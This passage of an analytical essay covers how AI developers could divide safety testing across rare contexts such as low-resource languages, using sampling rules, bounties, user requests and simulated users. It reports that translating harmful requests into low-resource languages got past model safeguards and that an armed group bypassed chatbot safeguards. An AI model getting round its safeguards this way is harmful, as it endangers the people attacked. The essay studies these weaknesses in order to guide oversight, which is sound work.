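Testing can be much quicker than waiting for complaints. In the earlier example of a rare context, one use in 100 failed and the average wait for a report was 20 months. Running 300 tests would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But much rarer failures need far more tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts will miss the problem about 95% of the time.

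The same rule shows that a lack of complaints means little in a rare context. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents say they haven't been burgled, burglary must be rare, but the same answer from 10% of residents is weaker evidence. Similarly, a lack of complaints about an AI is informative only to the extent that users would have reported a failure.

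In the earlier example, the rare context had 1,000 uses a month, and one failure in 200 led to a report. A year without reports covers 12,000 uses but provides only as much evidence as 12,000 ÷ 200 = 60 tests with no failures, so the failure rate could still be as high as 5%. In the common context, with a million uses a month, a year without reports would be equivalent to 60,000 such tests and would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000. Both calculations require the reporting rate, which is usually unknown where nobody has reported anything.

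### What counts as a random test

The 3/*n* rule applies to tests drawn at random from real use. Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Finding no failures on such a collection sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless there is some reason to think the collection resembles ordinary use. A developer could sample real Georgian conversations from its logs, with suitable privacy protections. Outsiders would have to ask Georgian speakers what they use the chatbot for, which is a rougher substitute.

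The tests must also be roughly independent. If a tester writes 12 questions and rewords each one 25 times, the 300 prompts provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the reworded versions, Kaur's formula treats the 300 prompts as about 88 independent tests, so a clean result shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 3.4%. For the same reason, Kaur counts a hundred attempts by an expert attacker as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last.

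Someone also has to recognise a failure, which is hardest in languages with few speakers. If the person or program judging the answers catches only half of the bad ones, 300 tests with no detected failures support a failure rate below 2% instead of below 1%.

A single prompt isn't a meaningful test when an answer is harmful only to a particular user, or when the harm builds up over weeks. A fair test would have to sample people and follow their conversations over time, so 300 tests would require following 300 people.

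Tests in a few places can also make reports from other places more useful. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes how Agostini, Pierson and Garg estimated the true condition of New York's streets with a statistical model that combined a million inspection ratings with over 9.6 million reports from residents. The inspections were unbiased but sparse, and the more plentiful reports came disproportionately from richer neighbourhoods. An AI developer could likewise test some contexts at random, compare the failures it found with the reports it had received, and estimate how often users in similar contexts report problems.

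## When is it right to give rare contexts less attention?

No developer or group of volunteers has the resources to test every rare context, so some contexts must get less attention than others. There is a good case for concentrating on the busiest ones, which software engineers were already making in the 1990s.

### Why busy contexts come first

Engineers can test a program by looking for inputs likely to break it, or by imitating ordinary use and fixing whatever goes wrong. *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1997) points out that imitating use tends to uncover the failures users would meet most often. Looking for inputs that break the program can uncover more faults, but it can also waste effort on ones that almost never matter.

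*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an older study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to AI. In the earlier invented example, the fault in the common context caused 100 failures a month and the one in the rare context caused 10. A developer who knew about both faults and could repair only one should repair the one in the common context, unless each failure in the rare context did more than ten times as much harm.

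However, an average over all users can hide a fault that some of them encounter often. The fault in the rare context affects only about 1 in 100,000 uses overall, but 1 in 100 uses in that context. Zhao therefore argues that a claim about reliability should specify the users and conditions it covers.

Traffic can also be a poor guide to future use. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that developers can't know the exact pattern of use before release, and that the best testing plan for one pattern may do badly for another. Low traffic may also result from faults, since people stop using a chatbot that answers badly in their language, and a developer who allocates testing by traffic will then neglect the contexts that most need work.

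### Failures prevented per test

The IBM comparison concerns faults that someone has already found. Finding them is easier where failures are frequent, and this can reverse the result. Suppose a context has *N* uses a month and a single fault that makes a proportion *p* of them fail. A random test reveals the fault with probability *p*, and a complete repair then prevents *N* × *p* failures a month. On average,

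failures prevented per month, for each test = *p* × (*N* × *p*) = *N* × *p*²

A formula by Frankl and colleagues gives the same result. The expected failure rate after *T* random tests is *p*(1 − *p*)^*T*, so the first test lowers it by *p*².

| | Common context | Rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average number of tests to find the fault | 10,000 | 100 |
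| Failures prevented per month by a repair | 100 | 10 |
| Failures prevented per month, for each test | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A test in the rare context is worth ten times as much as one in the common context, even though the rare context has a thousandth of the traffic. With that difference in traffic, it is better to test the rare context whenever its failure rate is more than about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) that of the common one.

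Testers gain this advantage only if they choose the rare context deliberately. If they sampled from all the product's uses, they would find that context's fault about once in 100,000 tests.

The rule also assumes that finding a problem once leads to a complete repair. This is doubtful for problems such as poor medical advice in a small language, which may have no single cause. If a repair removed only a fifth of the failures, a test in the rare context would be worth 0.02, still twice as much as a test in the common context.

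### How far repairs carry over

A developer may not need to test a rare context if repairs made elsewhere also improve it. Small deployments can benefit when the developer improves the model they share, although this won't fix software that the supplier added. For languages, several recent experiments have examined one kind of repair, training a model to refuse harmful requests.

The most encouraging study is *How I Aligned Your Model*, in which Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained small open-weight models in 44 languages and tested them in 60. In the 16 languages left out of training, the average rate of unsafe answers fell to between 2.1% and 3.3% on the three models compared, at most about one percentage point higher than in the languages included. But on one model, Apertus, the rate in Zulu barely fell.

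In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Training the larger model only in English removed most unsafe answers in six lower-resource European languages, including Latvian and Slovenian, but left 9.1%. Training it in all 12 languages studied left 0.8%, though this used 12 times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference. On the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better, leaving 3.3% compared with 6.0% for training in all 12 languages.

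In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) safety-trained models in English, Chinese and Korean with six standard methods. The results were much worse for Swahili, and about half of one model's answers in that language remained unsafe. They explain this by saying that a model's middle layers group sentences by meaning, whatever the language, while ordinary safety training depends more on the languages it uses. They therefore trained a small detector to recognise harmful requests from the middle layers, and this worked much better.

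| Training | Model | Languages left out of training | Unsafe answers before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 languages | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of 16 | 16.0% | 2.1% | 87% |
| 44 languages | Apertus-8B | Zulu | 12.4% | 9.7% | 22% |
| English only | Llama-3.1-70B, refusals stripped out | Average of 6 European languages | 68.7% | 9.1% | 87% |
| English, Chinese, Korean; six standard methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 46% | 19–38% | 17–59% |
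| English, Chinese, Korean; six standard methods | Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 0–21% |
| English, Chinese, Korean; middle-layer method | Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 56% | 13% | 77% |

Carry-over quickly reduces the value of testing in a rare context, because the rule squares the failure rate. If repairs made elsewhere removed half the failures in the example, a test there would be worth 0.025 instead of 0.1. If they removed more than about two-thirds, it would be better to test in the common context. Carry-over exceeded that threshold for the average language in the first and third rows, but not for Zulu on Apertus or for Swahili under any of the standard methods.

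It therefore seems a good reason to skip languages that a model already handles well, but not to skip languages with little text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 50 studies. It found that safety training transfers unreliably, and that most studies attribute this to the uneven mix of languages in the text models first learn from.

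Side effects can carry over to other languages too. After the training by Neuwinger and colleagues, the model Olmo refused 36% of harmless requests in Belarusian, up from 9%, though the training included no Belarusian. Human reviewers disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true figure may be lower. In Amharic, which the training did include, Olmo's unsafe answers rose from 6% to 23%. Its average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed both problems.

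All these experiments concern refusals. They don't show whether correcting a chatbot's advice about medicine doses in English would also correct it in Yoruba.

### The cost of entry

A developer may have to find translators and local experts before testing a rare context. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work as expensive and slow, and Krasnodębska and colleagues say that training for safety in each language separately is often impractical.

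In the example, the developer would need 100 tests on average to find the rare context's fault, and repairing it would prevent 10 failures a month. In the common context, the same benefit would take 1,000 tests at 0.01 each. The developer can therefore spend the equivalent of up to 900 tests on entering the rare context before the advantage is gone. In general,

break-even entry cost, in tests = (*N* × *p* ÷ failures prevented per test elsewhere) − 1/*p*

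This assumes that tests cost the same in both contexts. If each test in the rare context cost ten times as much, because a scarce expert had to judge every answer, the advantage would disappear even with no entry cost.

However, a developer who has paid the entry cost for a rare context may find more than one fault there. If the context had five separate faults, each spoiling 1 use in 100, finding them all would take about 230 tests on average, and repairing them would prevent 50 failures a month. The break-even entry cost would then rise to about 4,800 tests. The developer could also use the same prompts and experts to test the next model.

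Starting to test a rare context doesn't always take much time or equipment, either. Gaikwad's test of five languages took two hours on a laptop, though no speaker of those languages checked the results.

### Severity and unknown failure rates

The rule so far treats all failures as equally harmful. Frankl and colleagues (1998) acknowledge in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, a longer version of their study, that their model ignores the consequences of failure, which can vary greatly. The simplest correction is to multiply *N* × *p*² by the average harm per failure. If a failure in the rare context did five times as much harm as one in the common context, the break-even entry cost would rise from 900 to 4,900 tests.

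Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which a model answering in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Testers elsewhere would have had little reason to ask about those products. But the case doesn't show that failures in rare contexts are usually worse. Conversations about suicide are at least as serious, and more than a million people a week have them with ChatGPT.

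Developers also don't know the failure rate before they test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the rare context is as reliable as the common one, failing once in 10,000 uses, and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The average of these rates is about 1 in 900. Putting that average into the rule gives only 0.0012 failures prevented per test, which makes the context look like a poor target. But the developer should square each possible rate before averaging:

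1,000 × (0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.01

The first test in the rare context is therefore worth as much as one in the common context, and even a one-in-ten chance of a serious problem can justify running it.

After 100 tests without a failure, the chance that the context is the bad kind falls from 10% to about 4%, so another test is worth less. Exploration therefore works best when testers try many contexts briefly, which is practical only where starting on a new context takes little effort. The developer can also learn about similar contexts, such as related languages, from testing one of them, but the rule doesn't count that benefit.

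### Attackers and early warnings

Traffic is a poor measure of risk when attackers can choose a context because its safeguards are weak. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. An attacker with a translation program doesn't need to speak the language, and the victims may be anywhere, so a weakness in a language with few users can still endanger many people.

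This argument applies only to deliberate misuse, and the weakest context isn't always a rare one. Neuwinger and colleagues found that one larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave unsafe answers to 13% of harmful requests in English but 5% of the translated versions. The risk of attack is therefore a reason to check many contexts, including busy ones.

Problems in rare contexts may also point to risks elsewhere. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram, which operates around Lake Chad, had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other models to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. The same models are available around the world, so other groups could exploit the same weaknesses.

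The argument is much weaker for accidental failures. If a fault exists in both contexts of the example, users in the common one will usually encounter it first. The failure rate in the rare context would have to be more than 1,000 times as high to make up for its lower traffic. Early warnings from rare contexts are more likely to concern people who deliberately search for weaknesses, as Boko Haram seems to have done.

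### When efficiency and fairness disagree

So far the aim has been to prevent as much harm as possible for a given effort. It can also matter who remains exposed.

Developers learn from failures after release, but Gaikwad argues that this helps only people whose reports reach developers, so repairing reported faults faster would not protect anyone else. Testers, complaint forms and incident databases could then miss the same person year after year. The evidence for this is indirect, because studies of the different channels cover different people. Some improvements do seem to spread beyond the people who report faults. Outside English, Gaikwad measured a rate of unsafe answers far below the 79% from 2023, and considers this consistent with developers having learned from earlier incidents. But the two studies tested different models in different ways.

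A stronger claim is that every group of users, however small, is owed some minimum level of safety. Engineers have a version of this idea. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists the belief that software should be correct in all contexts as one reason to look for faults regardless of how often they occur.

Medicine offers a partial precedent. According to Gaikwad, the FDA kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, then reversed the policy and made their inclusion a standing expectation. The precedent is only partial because women are not rare, so their numbers would also have supported the change.

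A hypothetical case shows how the two aims differ. Suppose the developer has a budget for 6,000 tests, entering the rare context uses as much of that budget as 5,000 tests, and everyone uses the product once a day. The common context then has about 33,000 users and the rare one about 33.

| | Spend everything on the common context | Spend everything on the rare context |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left after entry | 6,000 | 1,000 |
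| Chance of finding the fault | 45% | almost 100% |
| Failures prevented per month, on average | 45 | 10 |
| Average benefit to each user in that context | one failure fewer every 60 years | one failure fewer every 3 months |

The common context is the better choice for efficiency, by more than four to one, but the rare one is the better choice for fairness, because its users face a failure rate 100 times as high and would each gain far more. If the failures are clumsy sentences, the developer should probably choose the common context. If they are dangerous medicine doses, it is hard to justify leaving 33 people at such a high risk so that 33,000 others can each avoid one failure in 60 years.

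However, rare users aren't always disadvantaged. A few wealthy traders with unusual software may have a high failure rate but plenty of money to test the product themselves. Fairness gives little reason to help them first, even if ranking by *N* × *p*² would put them first.

A minimum standard also needs a limit, because a developer can't promise flawless answers in thousands of languages. One reasonable compromise is to set a maximum rate of serious failures for every context in which a company offers its product, then put the remaining effort where it achieves the most. The company would be responsible for meeting this standard, since volunteers and bug hunters never promised to protect anyone.

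Even this would be expensive. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 3,000 random tests in each context, without a serious failure, to support a claim that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. It might instead withdraw the product from small languages, which would protect people from bad answers but also deprive them of good ones.

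## How could oversight effort be moved towards neglected contexts?

A company that sets a maximum failure rate for every context will soon run short of tests, so it has to decide how to divide them among contexts. It also needs people or programs to run them, and good testers are hardest to find for contexts that few people have examined.

### Dividing a fixed number of tests

Stratified sampling means dividing a population into groups, sampling each group separately, and combining the results weighted by group size. For example, a developer could divide a chatbot's conversations by language and have experts check some from each. The obvious plan is to check in proportion to use, so a language with 10% of the conversations gets 10% of the checks.

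In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a plan that also considers how much the outcomes vary within each group. Under Neyman allocation, the number of tests for a group is proportional to

share of use × standard deviation of the group's outcomes

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the standard deviation of the outcomes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the failure rate. When failures are rare, the outcomes hardly vary, so extra tests add little information.

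Suppose a developer has 1,000 tests. Ordinary uses make up 90% of the total and fail 0.1% of the time, while a neglected group makes up 10% and fails 5% of the time.

| | Ordinary uses | Neglected group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.032 | 0.218 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Tests under proportional allocation | 900 | 100 |
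| Tests under Neyman allocation | 566 | 434 |

Neyman allocation gives the neglected group more than four times as many tests as proportional allocation does. The true overall failure rate is 0.59%, and the standard error of its estimate falls from about 0.24 percentage points to 0.16. The developer would need about 2,240 tests allocated proportionally to match that precision.

Tests in neglected contexts often cost more because a scarce expert has to judge the answers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives a version of the rule that divides each group's figure by the square root of the cost per test. If a test in the neglected group cost four times as much as an ordinary one, and the developer could afford 1,000 ordinary tests, the group would get only about 151 tests, which would use about 60% of the money.

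Neyman allocation is designed to measure an average, however, so it can miss failures in individual contexts. Suppose the neglected group consists of 100 separate contexts. Each then gets about four tests, and a context that fails 5% of the time would pass all four about 81% of the time. The developer would have a fair estimate for the 100 contexts together but could not judge any one of them.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a context fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 tests without a failure, or 30,000 tests for 100 contexts. That is a minimum, because a context that fails only once in 1,000 uses has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests, and it would then need more tests to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

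A developer can still find the worst contexts with fewer tests. If it ran all 1,000 tests on the neglected group, ten per context, it would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in a context that fails 30% of the time, but only a 40% chance in one that fails 5% of the time.

### When nobody knows the failure rates

The rule also requires failure rates that the developer doesn't have. Estimating them from a few pilot tests in each context, then using the results to allocate the remaining tests, can be unreliable. A system that fails 5% of the time in some context will pass all ten pilot tests there about 60% of the time. Its outcomes would then appear not to vary, and the rule would allocate no more tests to that context. Morikawa and colleagues found that simple methods based on very small pilots could have more than ten times the squared error of better ones.

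Their own method chooses the tests one at a time. Before each test, it draws a plausible value for the variation in each group, given the results so far, and picks the group where another test would reduce the uncertainty most. A group with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so the method sometimes draws a high one and tests that group again. On a collection of online comments, this reduced the squared error by 7–14% compared with giving every group the same number of tests. The gain is small partly because the five groups were equal in size, which suits an equal split.

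Another approach is to use a smaller AI model to predict where a larger one will fail. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times, then directed more tests to questions where its answers differed. On models including GPT-5.4, this reduced the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by an average of 22.9%.

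The researchers also added a fixed amount to every group's estimated variation so that questions that looked easy still got tested. As a result, a question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one in the easiest group. This seems wise for rare contexts, because a small model that is weak in Yoruba might give the same wrong answer ten times, which would make the question look easy.

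*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) finds that using automatic scores to decide where people should check answers can help or harm. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can end up rarely selecting the prompts that matter most to a decision. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot is safe in Georgian should therefore set a minimum number of tests for Georgian and use Neyman allocation only for the remaining tests.

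### What people have tried

A developer can allocate its own tests by formula, but volunteers and bounty hunters choose what to test. There are several ways to attract them to neglected contexts, or to cover those contexts without them. Some have been tried on AI systems, while others have worked only in other fields or are still proposals.

| Way of moving effort | Use on AI systems by late 2026 |
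|---|---|
| Higher rewards for neglected contexts | Apparently only a proposal, though a birdwatching project has tried it |
| Letting users request a check | Tried on social media posts, but apparently not on chatbot answers |
| Recruiting local testers | Tried in Singapore's exercises and in joint tests by government institutes |
| Standing partnerships | Few examples, of which Kenya's role in the joint tests is perhaps the closest |
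| Reporting inside the product in the user's own language | Feedback buttons are common, but their effect in small languages is unclear |
| Automated probing and simulated users | Tried in several languages, with uncertain accuracy for rare users |
| Testing duties on deployers | Mostly proposals and laws not yet in force |
| Holding back release in untested contexts | A proposal, though companies often launch in some languages first |

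### Rewards for places nobody visits

The best field evidence on rewards comes from eBird, where birdwatchers submit checklists of the birds they see. Birdwatchers choose where to go, so most records come from near towns. In March 2015 eBird began a game called Avicaching in Tompkins and Cortland counties, New York. *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, by Xue, Davies and colleagues, describes how it worked.

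The organisers picked 50 publicly accessible places with no earlier eBird records, many on farmland or in forest. Birdwatchers earned points for every checklist from these places, which counted towards a lottery with prizes such as binoculars. Each week the organisers changed the points, using a model that predicted how far a reward would draw people from their usual sites.

Between mid-June and mid-September 2015, birdwatchers submitted 2,522 checklists from the two counties, 482 of them (19.1%) from the 50 places. Cortland, the less-visited county, had 202 checklists, compared with 87 in the same months of 2013 and 2014 combined. A measure of how unevenly birdwatchers spread their visits fell by about a quarter.

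There was no control group, so some of the increase in Cortland may have come from eBird's general growth. That growth is a poor explanation for the visits to the 50 places, though, since nobody had recorded birds there before. The results also cover only a period when rewards were offered, so they don't show whether people kept going afterwards.

The many new records were also useful. Xue and colleagues used Cortland's 2015 records to predict where four bird species would occur, with and without the Avicaching checklists. Adding the checklists improved the predictions a lot for the ovenbird, a forest species, but hardly at all for the house finch. Some of the improvement may come just from having more data.

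The Sonoran Joint Venture, a bird conservation partnership, copied the idea in 2018 with a similar game in the Colorado and Mojave Deserts, which inspired a project to visit neglected parts of Arizona. eBird describes a later round that used 514 locations to find out how much birdwatchers miss by staying near roads. Each route had one point on the road and four more up to 800 metres along a trail. An AI developer could similarly start with a common English question and move step by step towards a local question in a small language to see where the answers get worse.

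Avicaching rewarded people for looking, whatever they found. A bug bounty usually pays only for faults, so a tester who spends a day on a rare context and finds nothing wrong earns nothing, and the developer never learns that the context was tested. Paying for completed tests would solve both problems, but it would tempt people to submit careless or invented results, which AI makes easy to produce. To discourage this, the developer could include some answers with known faults among those being tested and pay only testers who notice most of them.

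Rewards can't redirect AI testers as easily as birdwatchers, because anyone with a car can visit a different wood, but a tester can't quickly learn Khmer to earn a bounty. Rewards should work best where people with the right knowledge already take part but spend their time elsewhere. For example, many bug hunters live in South Asia and might test chatbots in Hindi or Bengali. Commercial developers would probably also have to offer more than points and a chance to win binoculars, because asking a small community to improve a company's product for free is harder to defend than asking volunteers to help with bird conservation.

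### Requests from users

Organisers can let users say what needs checking instead of choosing the neglected places themselves. X added this to Community Notes in July 2024, and any user with a verified phone number can now request a note on a post. In the first version, X alerted only its best note writers, called "top writers", once a post had at least five requests or one request per 25,000 views, whichever was greater. The alert was shown for 24 hours.

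This rule was much harder for obscure posts to meet. A post with a million views needed 40 requests, or one per 25,000 views. A post with 1,000 views needed five, or one per 200, so its readers had to be 125 times as likely to make a request. X reduced the minimum from five requests to four in June 2025, which narrows the gap only slightly. It later began to consider how helpful each requester had been.

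*Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the first ten months. About 1.7 million people made 5.9 million requests on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of the posts reached five requests. The other posts received 47% of all requests, and none of those requests could produce an alert.

Among the English posts with at least five requests, 53.6% received a note. But many of these notes would have appeared anyway, since a typical post took 13.4 hours to collect five requests and a typical note took 8.2 hours to appear. Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted a note on about 12% of these posts, which is probably too high because their method counts too many people as top writers.

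Requests do little for less prominent accounts. Once a post had five requests, its author's follower count made no detectable difference to its chance of getting a note. But half of these posts came from accounts with more than about 327,000 followers, so requesters had already filtered out most obscure accounts before note writers chose which posts to address.

*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared requests for fact-checking notes with an equal number of notes. The requested posts averaged 4.8 million views, and the posts with notes averaged 2.2 million. A few viral posts can distort such averages, but the requests also favoured influential accounts and covered a narrower range of languages than the notes. Note writers who followed the requests would therefore focus even more on prominent posts.

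Some requests may also be of poor quality. Chuai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how misleading each requested post was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.40. People may be asking for notes on posts they dislike as well as posts that are false.

The alerts seem to change what volunteers write about. *The Effects of Request Alerts on the Diversity and Visibility* (Gong and Wu, 2026) studied 318 top writers and found that individuals covered a wider range of topics when they saw alerts, but that the group shifted towards the subject that was already most popular. Politics and conflict accounted for 38% of notes written without alerts and 47% of those written with them, while the share about health fell from 9% to 4%.

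Notes written in response to alerts were also 8 to 20 percentage points more likely to appear publicly, depending on the topic. Writers chose which alerts to answer, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference. The advantage shrank as writers moved further from their usual subjects, so an alert about a medical error will probably do more good if it reaches someone who already writes about medicine.

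A platform could keep the alerts but change what triggers them. It could alert writers to posts in languages with few notes, or to a random sample of posts for which only one person had requested a note. On X, checking one in a thousand of the posts that got fewer than five requests would have meant checking about 2,300 posts in ten months, enough to estimate how many serious falsehoods the five-request minimum excluded from alerts.

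Chatbot developers would have to do something similar, because most answers have only one reader and could never collect five requests. A developer could group requests about similar answers and reserve some reviewer time for requests that fit no group. Otherwise the most common complaints would take up all the reviewers' time, as the most popular posts do on X.

### Local testers and partnerships

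If a language has no active volunteers, the developer has to find and pay people who speak it. In the example of 100 neglected contexts, if two people each spent five minutes judging every one of the 30,000 answers, the work would take 5,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $20 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a supplier with a dozen clinics as customers could not.

Finding suitable local testers is likely to be harder than paying them, and the tests in Singapore and in African languages all depended on it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that public bodies should help organise such exercises, because general lists of harms often don't fit local norms. It reports that Singapore's government is also using data from the exercise there to develop new tests. Local testers' work can therefore remain useful after the exercise ends, although a fixed set of tests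 will gradually go out of date.

In a standing partnership, people who understood one model's faults can also check whether the next model still has them. Kenya's progress from annotating answers to designing tests suggests that partners can take on more of the work over time. But a partner that depends on the developer for money and access to the model may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. Funding from a public body or a group of developers would make such hesitation less likely.

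Partnerships can also wear out the people they depend on. Top writers produce about half of all Community Notes, and Chuai and colleagues warn that such a small group may burn out. The danger is greater in a small community. If only twenty people can judge medical answers in a language, every developer will ask the same twenty. Developers could share their results and pay testers for their time even when they find no faults, though a community should be free to decline.

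Local testers may not resemble the people most at risk. Someone recruited through a university probably speaks English well and knows how to check an answer. A farmer who reads only the local language may ask different questions and believe more of the answers. For rare illnesses and disabilities, patients' organisations may be better partners than language specialists.

### Reporting inside the product

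A report button beside each answer would reach people whom no recruiter would find. The popularity of X's request function suggests that many people will report something if it takes only a moment. A form in the user's own language could also automatically attach the model version and product name, which most reports now lack.

However, translating the form probably isn't enough. The AI Incident Database still got almost all its reports from English-language media years after it began accepting other languages, and the fraud research suggests that mistrust stops some people from complaining even when they know where to go. A company might earn more trust by telling each person what it did with their report, but this takes staff time, and the company would often have to admit that nothing has changed.

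Each added language also increases the work of reading reports. Machine translation can help sort them, but it is least reliable in the smallest languages, where a mistranslated complaint may look like nonsense. If a company offers a form in a language but has nobody to read the answers, it wastes users' effort.

Privacy is harder to protect in small groups. A useful report often includes the conversation, and in a language with few speakers, the reviewer may know the user who wrote it. Removing names may not be enough, and a minimum group size like Clio's would hide the contexts that most need attention. A better compromise is to show users what they are sending, restrict who can read it, and publish a description of the fault without the conversation.

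### Automated probing and simulated users

A program can test many contexts without requiring anything from the people in them. Cuevas and colleagues developed a method for generating local disinformation requests and have added it to PyRIT, a free red-teaming tool, so that others can adapt the method to new places.

The method tends to favour common stories over rare ones. Cuevas and colleagues found that requests based on groups of related claims succeeded 14% more often on average than requests based on single claims. Grouping claims therefore makes sense when looking for the most effective attacks, but a developer looking for rare problems should also test some claims that fit no group.

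People still had to check the results. An author who knew the language and culture read every request, and pairs of authors judged a sample of the models' answers. Agreement between the two people and the AI judge, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for the United States but 0.65 for India. Most of the disagreement came from one strict reviewer, so the Indian answers may not have been harder to judge. But with only one reviewer for India, the measured success rate would have depended heavily on who it was.

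Developers could also automate testing with simulated users. A developer asks one AI model to play, say, an elderly Georgian speaker with poor eyesight, and has it talk to the chatbot over several sessions. This could reveal harms that build up slowly, without exposing a real person to them. Each conversation costs little, so a developer could simulate thousands of rare users.

Simulated users may resemble the majority. A model's training data contains far more text by typical users than by elderly Georgians, so a simulated elderly Georgian may be a typical user who occasionally mentions poor eyesight. Cuevas and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI translation can bring Western ideas of other cultures into a test, and simulated users could do the same. Simulated users may also write more neatly than real ones, as Claude did in Anthropic's test of Clio. If the chatbot and the simulated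 user are based on the same model, they may share misunderstandings, and a bad conversation could look good.

A developer could check a simulation against a few dozen real conversations, shared with the users' consent. If the real users ask questions that the simulated ones never ask, running more simulations won't help. Simulated users are probably most useful for reproducing a problem that a real person has already reported, to see how often it occurs and whether a fix works.

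Automation can also do some of the volunteers' work. X opened Community Notes to AI note writers in 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. An AI writer could draft notes in languages that have few human writers, but X would still need enough people with differing views to rate them. In Bengali, AI writers might lengthen the queue of unapproved notes.

### Duties on deployers

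Developers of large models can't know every product that other companies build on them. A law or contract could therefore require deployers to test products with their own users in mind. A clinic, for example, knows which languages its patients speak and which patients have trouble using a phone.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* observes that companies building on a model may be unable or unwilling to test it thoroughly, and may trust that it is already safe. A legal duty to test would make that trust an inadequate excuse, but it would also take up staff time. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every test, 300 tests would take 50 hours, which is a lot for a clinic with three doctors.

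Giving the main duty to the product's supplier makes more sense. If twelve clinics use the same booking assistant, the supplier can run the 300 tests once instead of having each clinic repeat them. Each clinic would then need to test only what is different about its own patients and settings, and report any failures to the supplier. The supplier would still need information from the model's developer, such as a warning when an update might change the product's behaviour.

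The likely problem is that suppliers would test only to complete the paperwork. A supplier under pressure to show a clean result has reason to choose easy questions from typical patients. Random checks by a regulator or an independent tester would discourage this. Strict testing duties might also lead suppliers to stop serving small clinics or unusual patients, since each new context would bring more work and liability. Legal duties to report serious incidents wouldn't prevent suppliers from withdrawing, and they mostly apply only after someone has been hurt.

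### Holding back release

The strictest remedy is to keep a product out of a context until someone has tested it there, much as the Oversight Board advised Meta to delay Community Notes where the program lacks contributors.

For a chatbot, the main drawback of blocking a rare context is that people would lose good answers. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 uses a month fail. Blocking all 1,000 would prevent those 10 failures but also remove 990 answers that worked. It would do more good than harm only if an average failure did over 99 times as much harm as an average success did good. That could be true of medicine doses, but it is very unlikely for help with writing letters. A developer could therefore block only the dangerous subjects.

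People who lose access may also turn to a less safe model. In the *AfriGuard* tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was far safer in African languages than the small free model Llama 3.1 8B. If a company withdrew a model like Luna from a language it hadn't tested, users who switched to a model like Llama would be in more danger.

Another disadvantage of a complete block is that nobody will report faults in a product they can't use. If the developer never pays for separate tests, the context could remain untested and blocked indefinitely.

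A limited trial would avoid this. The developer could open the product only to volunteers who know it is untested, and have speakers of the language check the first 300 answers. At 1,000 uses a month, these would arrive in about nine days, though the developer would need many volunteers for the answers to be reasonably independent. The volunteers would have to agree to let reviewers read their conversations, and a qualified person would have to check any answer about something as dangerous as medicine doses before anyone acted on it.
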